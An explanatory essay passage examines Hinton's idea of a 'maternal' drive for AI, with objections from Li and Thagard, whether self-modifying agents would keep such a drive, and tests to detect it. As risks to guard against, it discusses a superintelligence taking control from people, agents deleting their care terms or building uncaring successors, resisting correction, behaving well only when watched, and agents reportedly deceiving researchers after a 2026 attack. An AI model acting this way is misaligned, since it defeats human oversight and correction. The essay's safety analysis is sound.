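A baby does not control its mother in most respects. It can make her feed and comfort it, but she decides where it lives and what it may touch. An AI that cared for people might likewise keep them alive without leaving them in charge. According to Ma, Hinton himself expects even a very benevolent superintelligence to take control away from people much of the time, because that is how to get things done.

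The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has a related objection to Hinton's framing. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, as Boran (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. Boran adds that the metaphor treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and that the concept of a maternal instinct is in doubt. Designers could avoid Boran's objections by specifying the drive without reference to mothers, but Li's would remain. A drive that only reduces distress would favour soothing people over letting them take risks. To protect people's agency, designers would have to make the drive treat a loss of agency as a deficit too.

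Hinton's comparison also leaves out how people control experts who know more than they do. Patients can refuse treatment, and voters can dismiss a government. Hinton would answer that such controls fail against a much more intelligent system. Boran quotes Hinton as saying that people can fire an assistant but not their mother. Hinton means this as a reason to want AI mothers, but it is also a risk, because people couldn't dismiss a bad one.

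### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers can't have maternal instincts. In Boran's summary, human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees that a maternal AI is implausible but argues that the missing biochemistry is only part of the problem. It considers an attentive AI easier to conceive of than a maternal one.

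If care means a felt emotion, Thagard may be right, and Yoshida and Man's agents are not a counterexample. But safety depends on the narrower question of whether a person's need changes what the machine does. In those agents, half of another agent's drive was enough to change an agent's behavior, without any hormones. Hormones in animals work partly as signals. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever after drugs imitated the signals of sodium deficiency, and a program can store and use a variable with a similar role.

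The distinction between simulated and real care still matters if it means the difference between showing care and being motivated by it. A language model can write sympathetic sentences because its training rewarded them, without the user's condition affecting any of its other choices. Those sentences don't show what the model will do when helping the user conflicts with its other goals.

Biology also makes a mother's care hard to remove. Hormones change her brain around the time of birth without her choosing it, and she can't reverse the change by thinking. If a program's care for people depended on a weight, developers, attackers or the machine itself could set that weight to zero in an instant. Thagard's objection is therefore stronger as a reason to doubt that artificial care would last than as a proof that it is impossible.

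### Would an agent that can change itself keep the drive?

Hinton argued in 2025 that most caring AI systems wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is Omohundro's argument about goal preservation, applied to care. A loving parent would similarly refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their child.

The argument works only if the agent cares about people themselves. Hinton's own example of a crying baby fits a different design, in which the agent acts to stop an unpleasant signal. A parent can stop the noise by feeding the baby or by putting on headphones. An agent driven by the signal would have a reason to delete its distress detector, which is the same problem as the rover's jammed fuel gauge.

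Care can also become an obstacle to an agent's other motives, as can the revulsion against self-modification that Omohundro considered. If the rover maps more when it ignores the astronaut, and judges changes to its code by mapping alone, it will remove the care term or build a second rover without one. LeCun's fixed costs would stop training from altering the term in the original rover, but wouldn't by themselves stop it from building another rover that lacks the term. The rover has to apply the care term when it evaluates changes to itself and designs for successors, as well as when it chooses where to drive.

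A drive can disappear by accident too. If each new version of a system has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it, the drive has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 versions. A system that cares about people would try to prevent such errors, but it would have to detect them first. Hinton's claim covers only "most" systems, and a few that lost the drive might gain an advantage over those that kept spending resources on people.

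By October 2026, Hinton was questioning whether developers could create a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to modify its own code, according to a report relayed by EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). At a science festival in Tenerife, he again compared AI to a growing tiger cub. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes how he also contrasted an obedient assistant with a mother designed to look after a helpless baby.

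A permanent drive would be harmful if it were even slightly wrong. For example, an agent with an excessive concern for people's physical safety would resist correction as firmly as an agent with the right amount. Designers could try to make the agent want correction as well, but that desire would also have to survive every change.

### How could anyone check the drive?

Helpful behaviour is weak evidence of care, because an agent can help for other reasons. It may be responding to signs of distress rather than the need behind them, or seeking its operators' approval. To tell these motives apart, tests have to separate things that normally occur together, as radio masts and fuel depots do in the rover's simulated world.

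| Test | If the rover responds to need | If it responds to signs of distress | If it seeks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm astronaut has a leaking suit | Helps | Carries on | Helps |
| An actor screams in a drill that the rover knows is safe | Carries on | Helps | Carries on |
| An astronaut is hurt, and the rover believes nobody will learn what it did | Helps | Helps | Carries on |
| The rover can repair a painful suit or just sedate the astronaut | Repairs it | Does either | Repairs it |

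Engineers could also measure how strong the drive is. If the rover lets its own need rise by one unit to spare an astronaut slightly more than two units, but refuses when it would spare the astronaut slightly less than two, its weight on the astronaut's need is about 0.5. They should repeat the measurement with strangers, people who criticise the rover and people who stand in the way of its task, because parental care is selective and an average over friendly users would hide that.

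In Yoshida and Man's agents, an engineer can read the number w in the code, set it to zero and check that the agents stop helping. A large network trained to behave kindly may contain no such number. Engineers would have to look for internal activity that tracks people's needs, alter it and see whether the network's behavior changes. If the behavior stays the same, the activity may represent those needs without motivating any help.

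A capable agent might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The third test in the table depends on the rover believing that nobody is watching, and better agents are harder to fool. Ma reports that the AI agents behind a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face conspired to deceive human researchers about what they had done. Testing a weak system also gives little evidence of how it would treat people once it no longer needed their help.

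An agent that can rewrite itself could pass every test and then remove its drive to care for people. Engineers would therefore have to prevent it from running a new version of itself, or building a successor, until they had repeated the tests on that version. This restriction can't depend on the drive, because an agent that had lost the drive would have no reason to obey it.
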